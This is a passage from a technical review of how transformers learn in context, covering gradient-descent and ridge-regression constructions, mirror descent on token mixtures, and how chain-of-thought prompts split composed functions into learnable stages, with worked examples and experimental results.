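To see whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on fresh regression tasks, each with ten demonstrations and ten unknown coefficients. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using a step size tuned for the same tasks. The two had the same error and made nearly the same predictions, including on inputs outside the training range, where both became less accurate together. They also averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for scale. The resulting layer performed just as well, so the match extends to the weights.

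This is strong evidence about one layer, but one linear attention layer can't do much else. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) prove in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that no such layer can do better than one gradient step on linear regression data, so any training that works well should find that solution. Deeper models have more freedom, which makes what they learn more informative.

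Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, proved that transformers with softmax attention and feedforward blocks can implement two algorithms. One is gradient descent, taking one demonstration at a time. The other is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ·w² to the squared error to keep the coefficients small. In the example above, a penalty of λ = 1 gives w = 10/(5 + 1) ≈ 1.67 and a prediction of 5 instead of 6. Ridge regression has an exact solution, which the transformer updates as each demonstration arrives. This takes more memory than gradient descent, because the residual stream has to hold a matrix of d² numbers for a problem with d coefficients.

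Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. They included prompts with fewer demonstrations than coefficients, where many sets of coefficients fit perfectly and reasonable methods give different predictions. On noise-free problems with eight coefficients, a 16-layer transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares and much further from those of ridge regression or of gradient descent run for one step or a single pass through the demonstrations.

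This doesn't rule out gradient descent. Starting from zero, many small gradient steps converge to the same answer as least squares. This holds even when there are too few demonstrations to determine the coefficients, if least squares then picks the smallest ones that fit. A 16-layer model could take many steps, so we learn little about whether it takes several by comparing it with a single step. We also can't tell from its final predictions whether it solves the problem exactly or approaches the solution over many steps.

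The best-matching method also changed with the model's depth and the noise in the data. Large models came close to the Bayesian prediction, which for noisy linear data with normally distributed coefficients is ridge regression with λ set by the noise level. So the learning-algorithm account is compatible with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, since a transformer could compute the Bayesian prediction by running a regression algorithm.

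Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the activations and recovered the coefficients from the late layers, though the probes had to be nonlinear and may have computed part of the coefficients themselves. They call these results preliminary. In von Oswald's construction, by contrast, the coefficients never appear.

### Faster than plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent is slow when some inputs vary much more than others. Suppose x has two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 1 and 0.1, and the prompt is very long. With a step size of 1 on the average loss, the first coefficient is right after one step. The error in the second shrinks by only 10 per cent per step, so 35 per cent of it remains after ten steps. A larger step would help the second coefficient but make the first overshoot.

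A transformer can get around this by computing a correction from the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper linear attention models were more accurate than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent they call GD++ described these models well. Each layer updates y and also multiplies the inputs by (I − γXXᵀ), where X contains all the demonstrated inputs, I is the identity matrix and γ is a learned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so the next step can progress more evenly.

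GD++ matched a five-layer model almost perfectly when each layer had its own step size and γ. The evidence from the weights was weaker than for one layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights still worked in a model that applied the same layer twice, but it increased the error in the five-layer model. Models with softmax attention also resembled the construction, though less closely.

Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. One such method squares the remaining fraction of the error at each step, while gradient descent multiplies it by a constant. Starting from 3 in the worked example, this method would reach 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98, while gradient descent would reach 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that trained transformers converge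 at such a second-order rate. All these methods eventually reach the same prediction, so the speed of improvement from layer to layer is a better test of which one the layers run than the final prediction is.

The correction can instead be part of the trained weights. In preconditioned gradient descent, a fixed matrix multiplies every gradient. In the two-entry example, the matrix would multiply the second component by 10, and both coefficients would be correct after one step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* that transformers learn this variant. A fixed matrix works well if the input variances stay the same from prompt to prompt, since the model can then learn them during training.

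### When more layers help

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) explains what further layers are for in linear attention, given that one preconditioned step can be exact. The answer depends on the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much each entry of x varies and how the entries vary together.

When the inputs vary equally in every direction, depth helps only if the prompt is fairly short. Without noise, a very deep model can solve the task once it has as many demonstrations as unknown coefficients. A one-layer model solves it only as the prompt grows without limit, because the inputs in a short prompt vary more in some directions than others by chance.

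When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others but the covariance is the same in every prompt, one layer is again enough for very long prompts. The average of yᵢxᵢ approaches Σw, where Σ is the covariance and w the true coefficients. If the layer's weights contain the inverse of Σ, a single multiplication recovers w.

The shortcut fails badly when the covariance changes. If a model has learned to multiply the second component by 10, as above, and the two variances are then swapped in a new prompt, each layer leaves 90 per cent of the error in the first coefficient. It multiplies the error in the second by 1 − 10×1 = −9, so more layers make the prediction far worse. Bordelon and colleagues also found that their trained models' error grew at every depth as the researchers rotated the covariance away from the one used in training.

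The third setting rotates the covariance at random for each new prompt. No stored matrix suits every prompt, so training leads to plain gradient steps that treat all directions alike. Adding layers now helps even when the prompt is unlimited in length. In the two-entry example, ten such layers would leave 35 per cent of the error in the low-variance direction, and twenty would leave 12 per cent, however the covariance is rotated.

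So extra layers let the model take more steps of a general procedure, which helps when it can't learn a shortcut in advance. The theory also predicts that widening a model without deepening it eventually stops helping, and vice versa. Bordelon and colleagues found that depth still improved accuracy in experiments with softmax attention. However, the simplified model behind the theory leaves the inputs unchanged from layer to layer, which excludes corrections such as GD++. A transformer that can make these corrections might need fewer layers than the theory predicts.

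On this account, every layer does much the same thing. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) propose a different benefit of depth, adaptive inference, in which the results of earlier layers determine what later layers measure.

### From regression to sequences of tokens

Regression on lists of numbers is very different from predicting text. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, study a closer task, in which the model must work out which earlier tokens matter. To generate each token, they pick one of the previous m tokens at random and draw the new token from probabilities that depend only on the one they picked. These probabilities are the same for all sequences, so a transformer can store them in its weights. The chances of picking the previous token, the one before it and so on are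 latent variables. They are drawn anew for each sequence, so the transformer has to infer them from the prompt.

These chances must be positive and add up to one, and an ordinary gradient step can violate both conditions. Mirror descent avoids this. The version used here multiplies each chance by an exponential factor that depends on the gradient, then rescales them all to add up to one. A softmax performs this kind of operation, so attention is well suited to it.

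D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer that takes one such step. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, each token has a 90 per cent chance of repeating the token it depends on, and m is 2. The prompt is A B A B A.

1. The first layer works out how well each earlier token explains the current one. At the third position, an A would follow from the A two places back with a probability of 0.9 and from the B just before it with a probability of 0.1. The attention weights are therefore 0.9 and 0.1. The fourth and fifth positions give the same result.
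2. The second layer averages these weights over the sequence, which again gives 0.9 for the token two places back and 0.1 for the previous one.
3. The third layer multiplies both averages by a learned step size and applies a softmax. With a step size of 4, the estimated chances are about 96 and 4 per cent. The next token depends on the B two places back in the first case and on the final A in the second, so the model gives B a probability of 0.96×0.9 + 0.04×0.1 ≈ 0.87.

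Three-layer transformers trained from scratch made predictions about as accurate as one step of mirror descent, and their attention patterns closely resembled the construction. In the trained models the researchers inspected, the first attention block had also learned the table of token probabilities. This evidence is unusually detailed for a trained model with softmax attention because it covers the intermediate quantities as well as the output.

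One step approximates the best possible prediction well for short sequences, but less well for longer ones. Five-layer models did better, about as well as two steps. D'Angelo and Flammarion don't claim that these models take two steps, and they have no construction for more than one.

### Lower layers transform, upper layers fit

Linear regression also assumes that y depends directly on x. In most interesting tasks, a model would first have to convert the input into a more useful form. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, built this into the task by generating the data as

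y = w·Φ(x) + noise

Φ is a small neural network with random weights and one to four stages. It stays the same in every prompt of an experiment while w changes, so a transformer can learn Φ during training but must learn w from the demonstrations. The best strategy is to compute Φ(x) for every input and then apply ridge regression to the pairs of Φ(x) and y. Guo and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this. In their construction, the lower layers compute Φ(x) and copy it to the position of the matching y, and the upper layers approximate ridge regression by gradient descent.

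They then trained 12-layer transformers with inputs of 20 numbers and up to 41 examples per prompt. The models' accuracy was close to optimal. To see where each step happened, they trained linear probes at every layer to predict Φ(x) at the position of x, Φ(x) at the position of the following y, and the ridge prediction.

Φ(x) became easier to read over the lower layers, then harder to read in the upper ones. It took more layers to appear when Φ had more stages. It also appeared in later layers at the position of y than at the position of x, as it would if the transformer copied it from x to y. The ridge prediction became steadily easier to read through all the layers. In one clear case with a four-stage Φ, the transformer had computed Φ(x) by layer 5, copied it in layer 6 and begun fitting w in layer 7. The division between these steps was less sharp in other runs, and the copies were imperfect.

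Guo and colleagues also tested the upper layers separately. They split a trained transformer at layer 4 and gave the upper part ordinary linear regression problems, with no Φ. The upper layers need input in the format that the lower layers produce, so the researchers trained a new one-layer transformer to convert the problems into that format. The combination was almost as accurate as the best possible method. The new layer alone had an error of 1.01, about the same as guessing, so the upper layers must have done most of the fitting.

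This is good evidence that a trained transformer can compute the stages of a composed function in the right order across its layers. But the model has to infer only the last stage from the demonstrations, because Φ is already in the weights. Inferring several unknown stages from one prompt is harder, and a chain of thought can simplify it by letting a regression solver handle one stage at a time.

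### Pretrained language models

Unlike language models, all the trained models above practised on the same kind of problem that researchers later tested them on.

The boldest claim about language models comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which reported that demonstrations change a model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning on them would. In-context learning would then imitate an update to the language model's own weights, whereas in von Oswald's construction for regression, gradient descent improves a small linear model that exists only implicitly in the activations.

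*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights and added an untrained model as a control. One measure compares the directions in which demonstrations and fine-tuning shift the output of each attention block. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across five datasets, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 and the untrained one between 0.04 and 0.18. An untrained model can't learn in context, so something other than in-context learning must produce these scores. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the trained model was clearly ahead on three of the five datasets, so the control doesn't account for all of the similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

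Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning adjusts early layers using error signals from later ones, whereas in a forward pass no information flows from later layers to earlier ones. They devised a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns only from its own early guess at the next token. With this version, the average scores rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but the resemblance is still weak.

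Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, also object to the regression account. One of their weaker arguments is that von Oswald's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, whose real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This comparison doesn't settle much because, as von Oswald and colleagues had already pointed out, only certain products of the matrices matter, and many sets of weights with few zeros would compute the same thing.

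The order of the demonstrations is a bigger problem. A gradient step that uses all of them at once gives the same result in any order, but language models are often sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues put eight demonstrations of a news-classification task into ten different orders, and LLaMA-7B's predictions varied more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning. Akyürek's construction processes the demonstrations one by one, so order could matter, but variants of fine-tuning that do the same were also less sensitive to order than in-context learning. This rules out an exact equivalence. A model could still run an approximate learning algorithm and, for unrelated reasons, pay more attention to recent demonstrations.

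Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on between one and eight demonstrations and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those from in-context learning. The two methods shared fewer of these tokens than two in-context runs with the demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed many more demonstrations. On the news task, it reached 42 per cent accuracy with eight and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. They suggest that, when learning in context, the model recognises the task and uses what it already knows, which fits the evidence on task vectors.

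These experiments make it unlikely that in-context learning works like fine-tuning the whole model. They are less informative about a small implicit model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues tested that version by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search all the other possibilities. They also accept that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis, and that a version restricted to certain tasks may be more reasonable. News classification is probably a poor test of that version, because the model already knows what the categories mean. With an unfamiliar numerical rule, the model would be more likely to need to fit something to the examples.

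The regression construction also implies something more specific than either study tested. If a language model used it, the activations at the demonstrated answers should come to represent the part of each answer that the current fit doesn't explain, and this remainder should shrink from layer to layer. Researchers could look for the remainder with probes, then patch it to see whether the model's prediction changes the way a gradient step would change it.

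## How does a chain of thought split a composed function into learnable steps?

A chain of thought splits a composed function by showing the input and output of every stage. The model can then learn each stage as a separate, simpler problem instead of inferring them all at once from the first input and the last output. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the transformer had stored every stage except the last in its weights, so it had only one regression to solve in each prompt. *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2023) studies a harder case, in which every stage is new in each prompt. It proves that a transformer can learn the stages one at a time, and its experiments suggest that small trained transformers do something similar.

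### Three kinds of prompt

In the main task, the transformer has to learn a target network with two stages from the prompt. The target network takes an input x of d numbers, turns it into k intermediate numbers called hidden features, and combines those into a single output:

s = ReLU(Wx)

y = v·s

W is a table of weights with k rows and d columns, v is a list of k weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers draw a new W and v at random for each prompt and use them for every demonstration in that prompt. They compare three settings.

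| Setting | Each demonstration shows | The model answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | x, y | y |
| CoT-I | x, s, y | y |
| CoT-I/O | x, s, y | s, then y |

"I" stands for input and "O" for output, the places where the intermediate steps appear. In the antonym example, plain demonstrations read "hot → Cold". With CoT-I, they read "hot → cold → Cold", but the model must still answer "Slow" directly. With CoT-I/O, the model writes "slow" before "Slow".

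The comparison separates the possible benefit of seeing intermediate steps in the demonstrations from that of computing the answer in stages. Plain and CoT-I prompts both require the answer in one forward pass, so they differ only in how much the demonstrations reveal. CoT-I and CoT-I/O use the same demonstrations, but CoT-I/O gives the model a forward pass for each stage. However, Li and colleagues trained a different model for each setting, and only the CoT-I/O training corrected errors on s as well as on y, so some of the advantage of CoT-I/O may come from this more detailed feedback.

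### Filter, then learn

Li and colleagues propose that the model repeats two operations. It first filters the prompt down to the inputs and outputs of one stage, then learns that stage from those pairs, as in ordinary in-context learning.

A small example has two inputs, two hidden features and two demonstrations. The hidden weights are W, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and v = (2, 3). The example uses a leaky ReLU, which here halves negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

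| | x | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Demonstration 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| Query | (2, 1) | ? | ? |

1. The model keeps the x and s columns and ignores y.
2. It undoes the leaky ReLU, which turns −0.5 back into −1. The first hidden feature is then 1 in both demonstrations, so its weights must be (1, 1). The second is 1 and −1, so its weights must be (1, −1). Applied to the query, these weights give 3 and 1, and the model writes s = (3, 1).
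3. In the next forward pass, it keeps the s and y columns and ignores x.
4. It now needs weights that satisfy v₁ + v₂ = 5 and v₁ − 0.5v₂ = 0.5. The solution is (2, 3), so the answer is 2×3 + 3×1 = 9.

Without the s column, the prompt would contain only two outputs, 5 and 0.5, to determine six weights. Infinitely many target networks would fit both outputs but give different answers to the query.

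### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers target networks with any number of stages, L, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a leaky ReLU. For any error ε > 0, some transformer comes within ε of the target network's output after L forward passes. Its lower layers filter the prompt, and its upper layers fit the current stage by gradient descent.

The filtering part takes seven layers, however long the prompt is. Every token has labels for its position in the prompt and its slot in the demonstration (1 for x, 2 for s, 3 for y). A flag marks the query and anything the model has written since. The example prompt starts with seven tokens, and only the query has a flag.

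1. The first attention block works out the length of the prompt, 7.
2. The next attention block averages the flags over all the tokens, which gives 1/7. Multiplying this by the length gives 1, the number of the stage to solve.
3. Feedforward blocks compare this number with the slot labels. They mark the tokens in slot 1 as inputs and those in slot 2 as outputs, and set everything else to zero.

After the model has written s, the prompt has eight tokens and two flags. The average is 2/8, so the same calculation gives 2, and the model selects slots 2 and 3. The transformer can therefore move through the stages without any change to its weights. Li and colleagues usually credit attention with the filtering, but in this construction attention only helps to identify the stage. A feedforward block removes the unwanted tokens, by computing

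x + ReLU(−Cb − x) − ReLU(−Cb + x)

Here b is 1 for tokens to keep and 0 for the rest, and C is a large number. If b is 1, both ReLU terms are zero and x is unchanged. If b is 0, they add up to −x, which cancels x.

For the learning part, Li and colleagues assume a transformer that can run gradient descent on linear regression, which Akyürek and colleagues, among others, had shown to be possible. The theorem adds the filtering and the loop over stages. The proof also relies on the leaky ReLU, because an ordinary ReLU turns both −1 and −5 into zero, so the model couldn't recover the original numbers. The two-stage experiments use an ordinary ReLU, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

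The demonstrations must also give each stage inputs that cover every possible direction. The condition number κ measures how uneven that coverage is, as the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix that contains the stage's inputs. If there are fewer demonstrations than numbers in each input, the inputs miss at least one direction and κ is infinite. If κ is finite for every stage, the number of gradient steps needed grows in proportion to κ²·log(1/ε), using the largest κ of any stage.

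This can take many steps. An input whose two entries have variances of 1 and 0.1, as in the earlier regression example, has a κ² of about 10 in a long prompt. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 then needs 44 steps to reduce the error in the slower coefficient to 1 per cent. A transformer that uses one layer per step would need 44 layers, but the ones in Li and colleagues' experiments had at most 12. If those models solve the regressions accurately, they probably use a faster method, such as the corrected gradient steps that von Oswald and colleagues found.

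Errors also build up along the chain, since each stage starts from the model's own estimate of the previous stage's output. The theorem limits the error after stage ℓ to about ℓ·ε/L. This bound omits the size of each stage's weights, which the proof treats as a constant. A target network whose stages magnify their inputs would also magnify earlier errors.

This is an existence proof, so training may not find these weights. The trained models also can't use exactly the same circuit, because they can only attend to earlier tokens, while the construction lets every token attend to every other one.

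### How many demonstrations does it take?

When the hidden features are visible, the first stage is k separate regressions, one for each feature, with d unknown weights each. They all use the same inputs, so d demonstrations are enough for all of them. The second stage is one regression with k unknown weights and needs k demonstrations. Both stages can use the same demonstrations, so the total needed is max(k, d).

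Learning from plain demonstrations takes on the order of k×d of them. With d = 10 and k = 8, that is about 80, compared with 10 when the steps are visible. The target network has 88 weights, 80 in W and 8 in v. Doubling a row of W and halving the matching entry of v doesn't change the outputs, so they depend on only 80 independent numbers. Each plain demonstration gives one equation, for the value of y, while one that also shows the eight hidden features gives nine. Ten of these give 90 equations for the 88 weights.

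Much of the saving therefore comes from extra information. In each demonstration, the chain includes eight numbers that a plain prompt leaves out, and whoever writes the demonstration has to know them.

The counts are for recovering the weights exactly. A model that has learned how the weights are distributed could make reasonable guesses from fewer demonstrations. But an ordinary ReLU sets about half of the hidden features to zero, and a zero shows only that the original number wasn't positive, so getting ten exact equations for a given feature would take about 20 demonstrations on average.

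The same reasoning applies beyond regression. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, had already proved a related result for two composed functions. If the model writes the intermediate result before the answer, the error in each step depends on the complexity of only one function. This advantage disappears if the intermediate result comes after the answer, as an explanation. Later theorems generalise the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable* shows that a chain of thought makes a task only as hard as its hardest step. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, bound the total error by a weighted sum of the errors on the steps.

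### Tests on small transformers

Li and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on these prompts, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their tiny, small and standard models have 3, 6 and 12 layers, all narrower than those in OpenAI's own GPT-2 models. With d = 10, k = 8 and up to 100 demonstrations, the models' success depended on both their size and the kind of prompt.

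| Model | Plain | CoT-I | CoT-I/O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 3 layers | fails | fails | fails |
| Small, 6 layers | fails | fails | succeeds with about 60 demonstrations |
| Standard, 12 layers | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

The visible steps in CoT-I prompts are enough for the 12-layer model but not for the 6-layer one. The smaller model could presumably learn each stage but not fit both into a single forward pass, and writing the intermediate step means it doesn't have to. Li and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the number of heads and the width of the residual stream separately. The number of layers made the clearest difference, as expected if the regression solver takes several layers.

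The failure with plain prompts is harder to interpret, because a hundred demonstrations may have been too few. By the count, 80 should be enough, but the CoT-I/O model needed about 60 where the count was 10. With a similar margin, plain prompts would need nearly 500. Li and colleagues also tried longer plain prompts on an easier target network with only four hidden features. The small model stopped improving however many demonstrations it saw, while a larger one eventually learned the task. Plain prompts thus carry little information per demonstration and need a bigger model to make use of it.

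The absolute numbers differ from the theory, but they change with d and k largely as predicted. The CoT-I/O model needed the same number of demonstrations for target networks with 4, 8 or 16 hidden features. When Li and colleagues doubled d from 10 to 20, it needed twice as many. The theory also predicts a small increase from k = 8 to k = 16 when d is 10, which didn't appear. This is probably because the ReLU makes the first stage take far more than d demonstrations in practice, so it remains the harder stage.

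Li and colleagues gave the model the correct hidden features and measured its error on each stage separately. Increasing the number of hidden features, k, to 64 left the first-stage error unchanged but raised the second-stage error, making the second stage the harder one. The error of the whole chain closely followed the first-stage error for k = 4 and 16, and the second-stage error for k = 64. This is good evidence that the model learns the two stages separately.

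The researchers attribute the remaining error at k = 64 partly to too few demonstrations, since even 100 weren't enough. But 100 noise-free demonstrations should determine 64 weights. In the second stage, the transformer matched least squares for 4 and 16 hidden features but not for 64, which suggests that the model was too small to solve such a large regression.

Li and colleagues also trained separate transformers on each stage alone, using only pairs of x and s or only pairs of s and y. These performed about as well as the corresponding stages of the CoT-I/O model. This is the expected result if the CoT-I/O model filters the prompt, because filtering reduces each stage to the same problem that the single-stage transformer solves.

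Most of these tests use target networks and inputs from the same distribution as the training data. In the rest, Li and colleagues added noise to the demonstrations or used smaller target networks than in training. A CoT-I/O model trained on networks with ten inputs and eight hidden features remained about as accurate with as few as four hidden features or six inputs. Its error grew in proportion to the noise, but it was more robust than the plain model. These changes are fairly mild, since the targets are still random two-stage networks like those in training.

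### Six stages built from four matrices

A second set of experiments uses a longer chain and a different kind of learning. The target network now has six stages, and each multiplies a list of five numbers by a matrix, with no ReLU. The researchers chose four matrices at the start and built every target network from them, in both training and testing. Each matrix preserves the Euclidean length of the list, so no stage magnifies errors.

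The transformer can therefore store the matrices in its weights, but it has to infer from the prompt which matrix each stage uses. One demonstration is enough if it shows every step, because the model can then check which of the four matrices turns each stage's input into its output.

Showing fewer steps means that each visible step combines several matrices, and the model has more combinations to remember.

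| Visible steps, including the answer | Matrices per step | Combinations to remember |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 64 |
| 1 (plain) | 6 | 4,096 |

Small GPT-2 models given two, three or six steps all made accurate predictions after a single demonstration, but the plain model didn't. Its error matched that of least squares, which needs five demonstrations to determine a function of five inputs. It had evidently learned to treat the whole chain as one linear regression, without using the fact that only 4,096 functions were possible.

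The chain helped here by reducing what the model had to memorise. The failure without it was not due to a shortage of equations, as in the two-stage task, because a single plain demonstration normally contains enough information to identify the right combination. Different combinations almost always give different outputs. Sparse training data was not the cause either, since with 64 prompts per training step and 500,000 steps, the model saw each combination nearly 8,000 times on average.

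The result resembles what Gibson and colleagues found with Markov chains, where transformers recognised known chains when there were few and used a general counting method when there were many. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 64 combinations were few enough to memorise, but 4,096 were apparently too many, at least for a small model trained this long. The result also shows that the learning phase needn't involve gradient descent. Once the model has isolated a stage, it can solve that stage by recognition or by regression, depending on what it learned in training.

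More visible steps also made training faster. The model that saw all six steps learned first, and its error on the whole task fell suddenly at about 15,000 training steps and again at about 25,000. Li and colleagues measured the error on each stage separately, again using correct intermediate values as input. The error on stages two to six fell at about 15,000 training steps, and the error on stage one fell at about 25,000.

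Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns to predict each stage independently. It learned the first stage later than the other five, which does suggest that it learned that stage separately. But it learned the other five together, and since every stage draws on the same four matrices, it may have learned a single procedure and applied it to all five. They don't explain why the first stage took longer.

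### Does the model really filter?

The most direct evidence comes from replacing parts of the prompt with noise. To test stage three, for example, Li and colleagues kept that stage's input and output in every demonstration and replaced all the other values with random numbers. The error stayed exactly the same for every stage and throughout the first 50,000 training steps, though it should have risen if the model used those other values. In the two-stage task, replacing y with zeros or random numbers also did not change how well the model predicted the hidden features.

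So the model's prediction for one stage doesn't depend on the values that belong to the others. This behavioural evidence doesn't show whether attention skips the irrelevant tokens, a feedforward block erases them as in the theorem, or the model reads them and discards them later. Li and colleagues didn't patch activations or ablate heads, and nobody has shown that a trained model counts flags the way the proof describes. Because the demonstrations all have the same length, a simpler circuit could find the right pairs by position.

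Kothapalli, Firooz and Sanjabi (2025), in *CoT-ICL Lab*, studied attention patterns in a similar task with discrete tokens. A small random neural network computes each new token in the chain from a few earlier ones, called its parents. The model must infer from the demonstrations which tokens are the parents and what the network does to them. This is considerably harder than the regression task, with up to four parents to find and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and accuracy fell from one token to the next along the chain.

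The researchers then made the task easier by using the same small networks in every prompt, so the transformer could store them and only had to find the parents. In a trained four-layer model, the last layer's attention, averaged over its heads, fell mostly on the correct parents, and it picked them out more reliably as the model's accuracy rose during training. Attention seems to be selecting the relevant tokens here. But Kothapalli and colleagues found no such pattern when the model had to learn new functions from each prompt, as in Li and colleagues' two-stage task. A transformer might still filter in that case, perhaps in other layers or in a form that averaging over heads conceals.

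Strict filtering isn't always the best strategy either. Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, analyse a task in which the intermediate step is exact but the outputs in the demonstrations are noisy:

z = β·x

y = z + noise

A filtering model predicts y from pairs of z and y alone, so any error in its own estimate of z carries over to the answer. Cui and colleagues compare it with a model that also keeps x in view. In a single linear attention layer, the prediction for the query x_q then becomes

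ŷ = (1/D)·Σ yᵢ·[a·(xᵢ·x_q) + b·(zᵢ·ẑ_q)]

where D is the number of demonstrations, ẑ_q is the model's estimate of the intermediate step, and the weights a and b add up to one. Filtering corresponds to a = 0. With ten inputs and a noise variance of 1, their formulas give an optimum at a ≈ 0.36 and b ≈ 0.64. Compared with filtering, this reduces the avoidable error by about 8 per cent when the prompt is long. The gain is modest, but it shows that the original input can partly correct a mistake in the written step. Their simulations, which used a modified version of Li and colleagues' code, also favoured the model that kept all the steps.

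This is consistent with the noise-filling result, because the outputs in Li and colleagues' task contain no noise and the training prompts always include the correct hidden features, so the other columns add no information. Training under those conditions doesn't reward a model for checking its written steps against the original input. Chains of thought in natural language do contain mistakes, and a language model that filtered as strictly would be more vulnerable to them.

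### When the demonstrations omit the steps

In Li and colleagues' two-stage task, every worked demonstration includes the hidden features. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the discrete-token task to test what happens when demonstrations lack their intermediate steps. They trained a 12-layer transformer only on demonstrations with full chains and made it write out its steps. Its accuracy was about 93 per cent when all 39 demonstrations in the prompt had chains, and about 18 per cent when none did.

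A model that learns each stage from its input-output pairs should fail in this way, because the prompt no longer contains those pairs. But training also contributed to the drop, since the model had never seen a demonstration without a chain. Training on a mix of demonstrations with and without chains improved accuracy on prompts with no worked steps by up to 300 per cent, but models trained only on demonstrations without chains couldn't produce the intermediate steps at all.

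Stronger language models may not need to learn the stages from the prompt. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of open models on mathematics problems, with an instruction to reason step by step. Adding worked demonstrations generally didn't improve the accuracy of stronger models, such as the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 series. Earlier evaluations had found a benefit partly because the scoring software checked the wrong place for the answer, and the demonstrations led models to put it there. Even replacing half of the text in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference in most cases.

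Older and weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B, did benefit from worked demonstrations. Stronger models have presumably learned the relevant steps in training, so they don't have to learn them from the prompt. Li and colleagues' mechanism concerns functions that the model can learn only from the prompt, so these results don't test it, but they suggest that it has little to do with how strong models solve school mathematics. The mechanism could matter more with unfamiliar tasks and long prompts. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* interprets the effect of many worked demonstrations as learning from the prompt, not just pattern matching on a larger scale, and advises choosing demonstrations that the model can easily understand.

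Writing out steps can also hurt performance. *The Curse of CoT* tested 16 language models on nine datasets in which the model had to infer a pattern from examples, and found that chain-of-thought prompting consistently did worse than answering directly. Li and colleagues' count gives no reason to expect the model to need fewer demonstrations when they show only inputs and outputs. Steps the model generates itself may help it compute the answer, but they add no new equations about the hidden rule.

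## When do worked steps make a hard task learnable?

Worked steps make a hard task learnable when each step is easy to learn and the demonstrations mostly show the steps correctly. The counts in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* applied to one kind of target network, whose stages the model could learn by regression. *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, by Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), extends the idea to any task that splits into a fixed number of learnable steps.

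### The hardest step sets the difficulty

In this theory, a task is a family of functions, and a learner is a procedure that turns N demonstrations into a predictor. The learner can learn the task if, for any ε and δ greater than zero, some number of demonstrations N(ε, δ) is enough to keep the predictor's error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in the family. It learns the task efficiently if N(ε, δ) and the learner's running time grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

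A demonstration with k steps has the form x, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, y. The learner fits a separate predictor hᵢ to each step, using only that step's input-output pairs, then applies the predictors in sequence. Each predictor is a linear model on fixed nonlinear features, hᵢ(z) = Wᵢφᵢ(z), and gradient descent finds Wᵢ. Yang, Li and Wipf prove that a transformer can carry out this procedure with t layers for each step, where t is the number of gradient updates.

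The main argument is short for two steps. Write f₁ and f₂ for the true functions. The error on an input x is then

h₂(h₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(x)) = [h₂(h₁(x)) − h₂(f₁(x))] + [h₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(x))]

The first bracket is the first step's mistake after it has passed through h₂, which can magnify it by at most some factor Λ. The second is the mistake that h₂ makes on a correct input. Because (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b², the average squared error is at most 2Λ²Δ₁ + 2Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the errors of the two steps. For k steps the same reasoning gives cₖ(Δ₁ + … + Δₖ), with a constant cₖ that depends on how much the predictors magnify mistakes. The number of demonstrations needed is therefore

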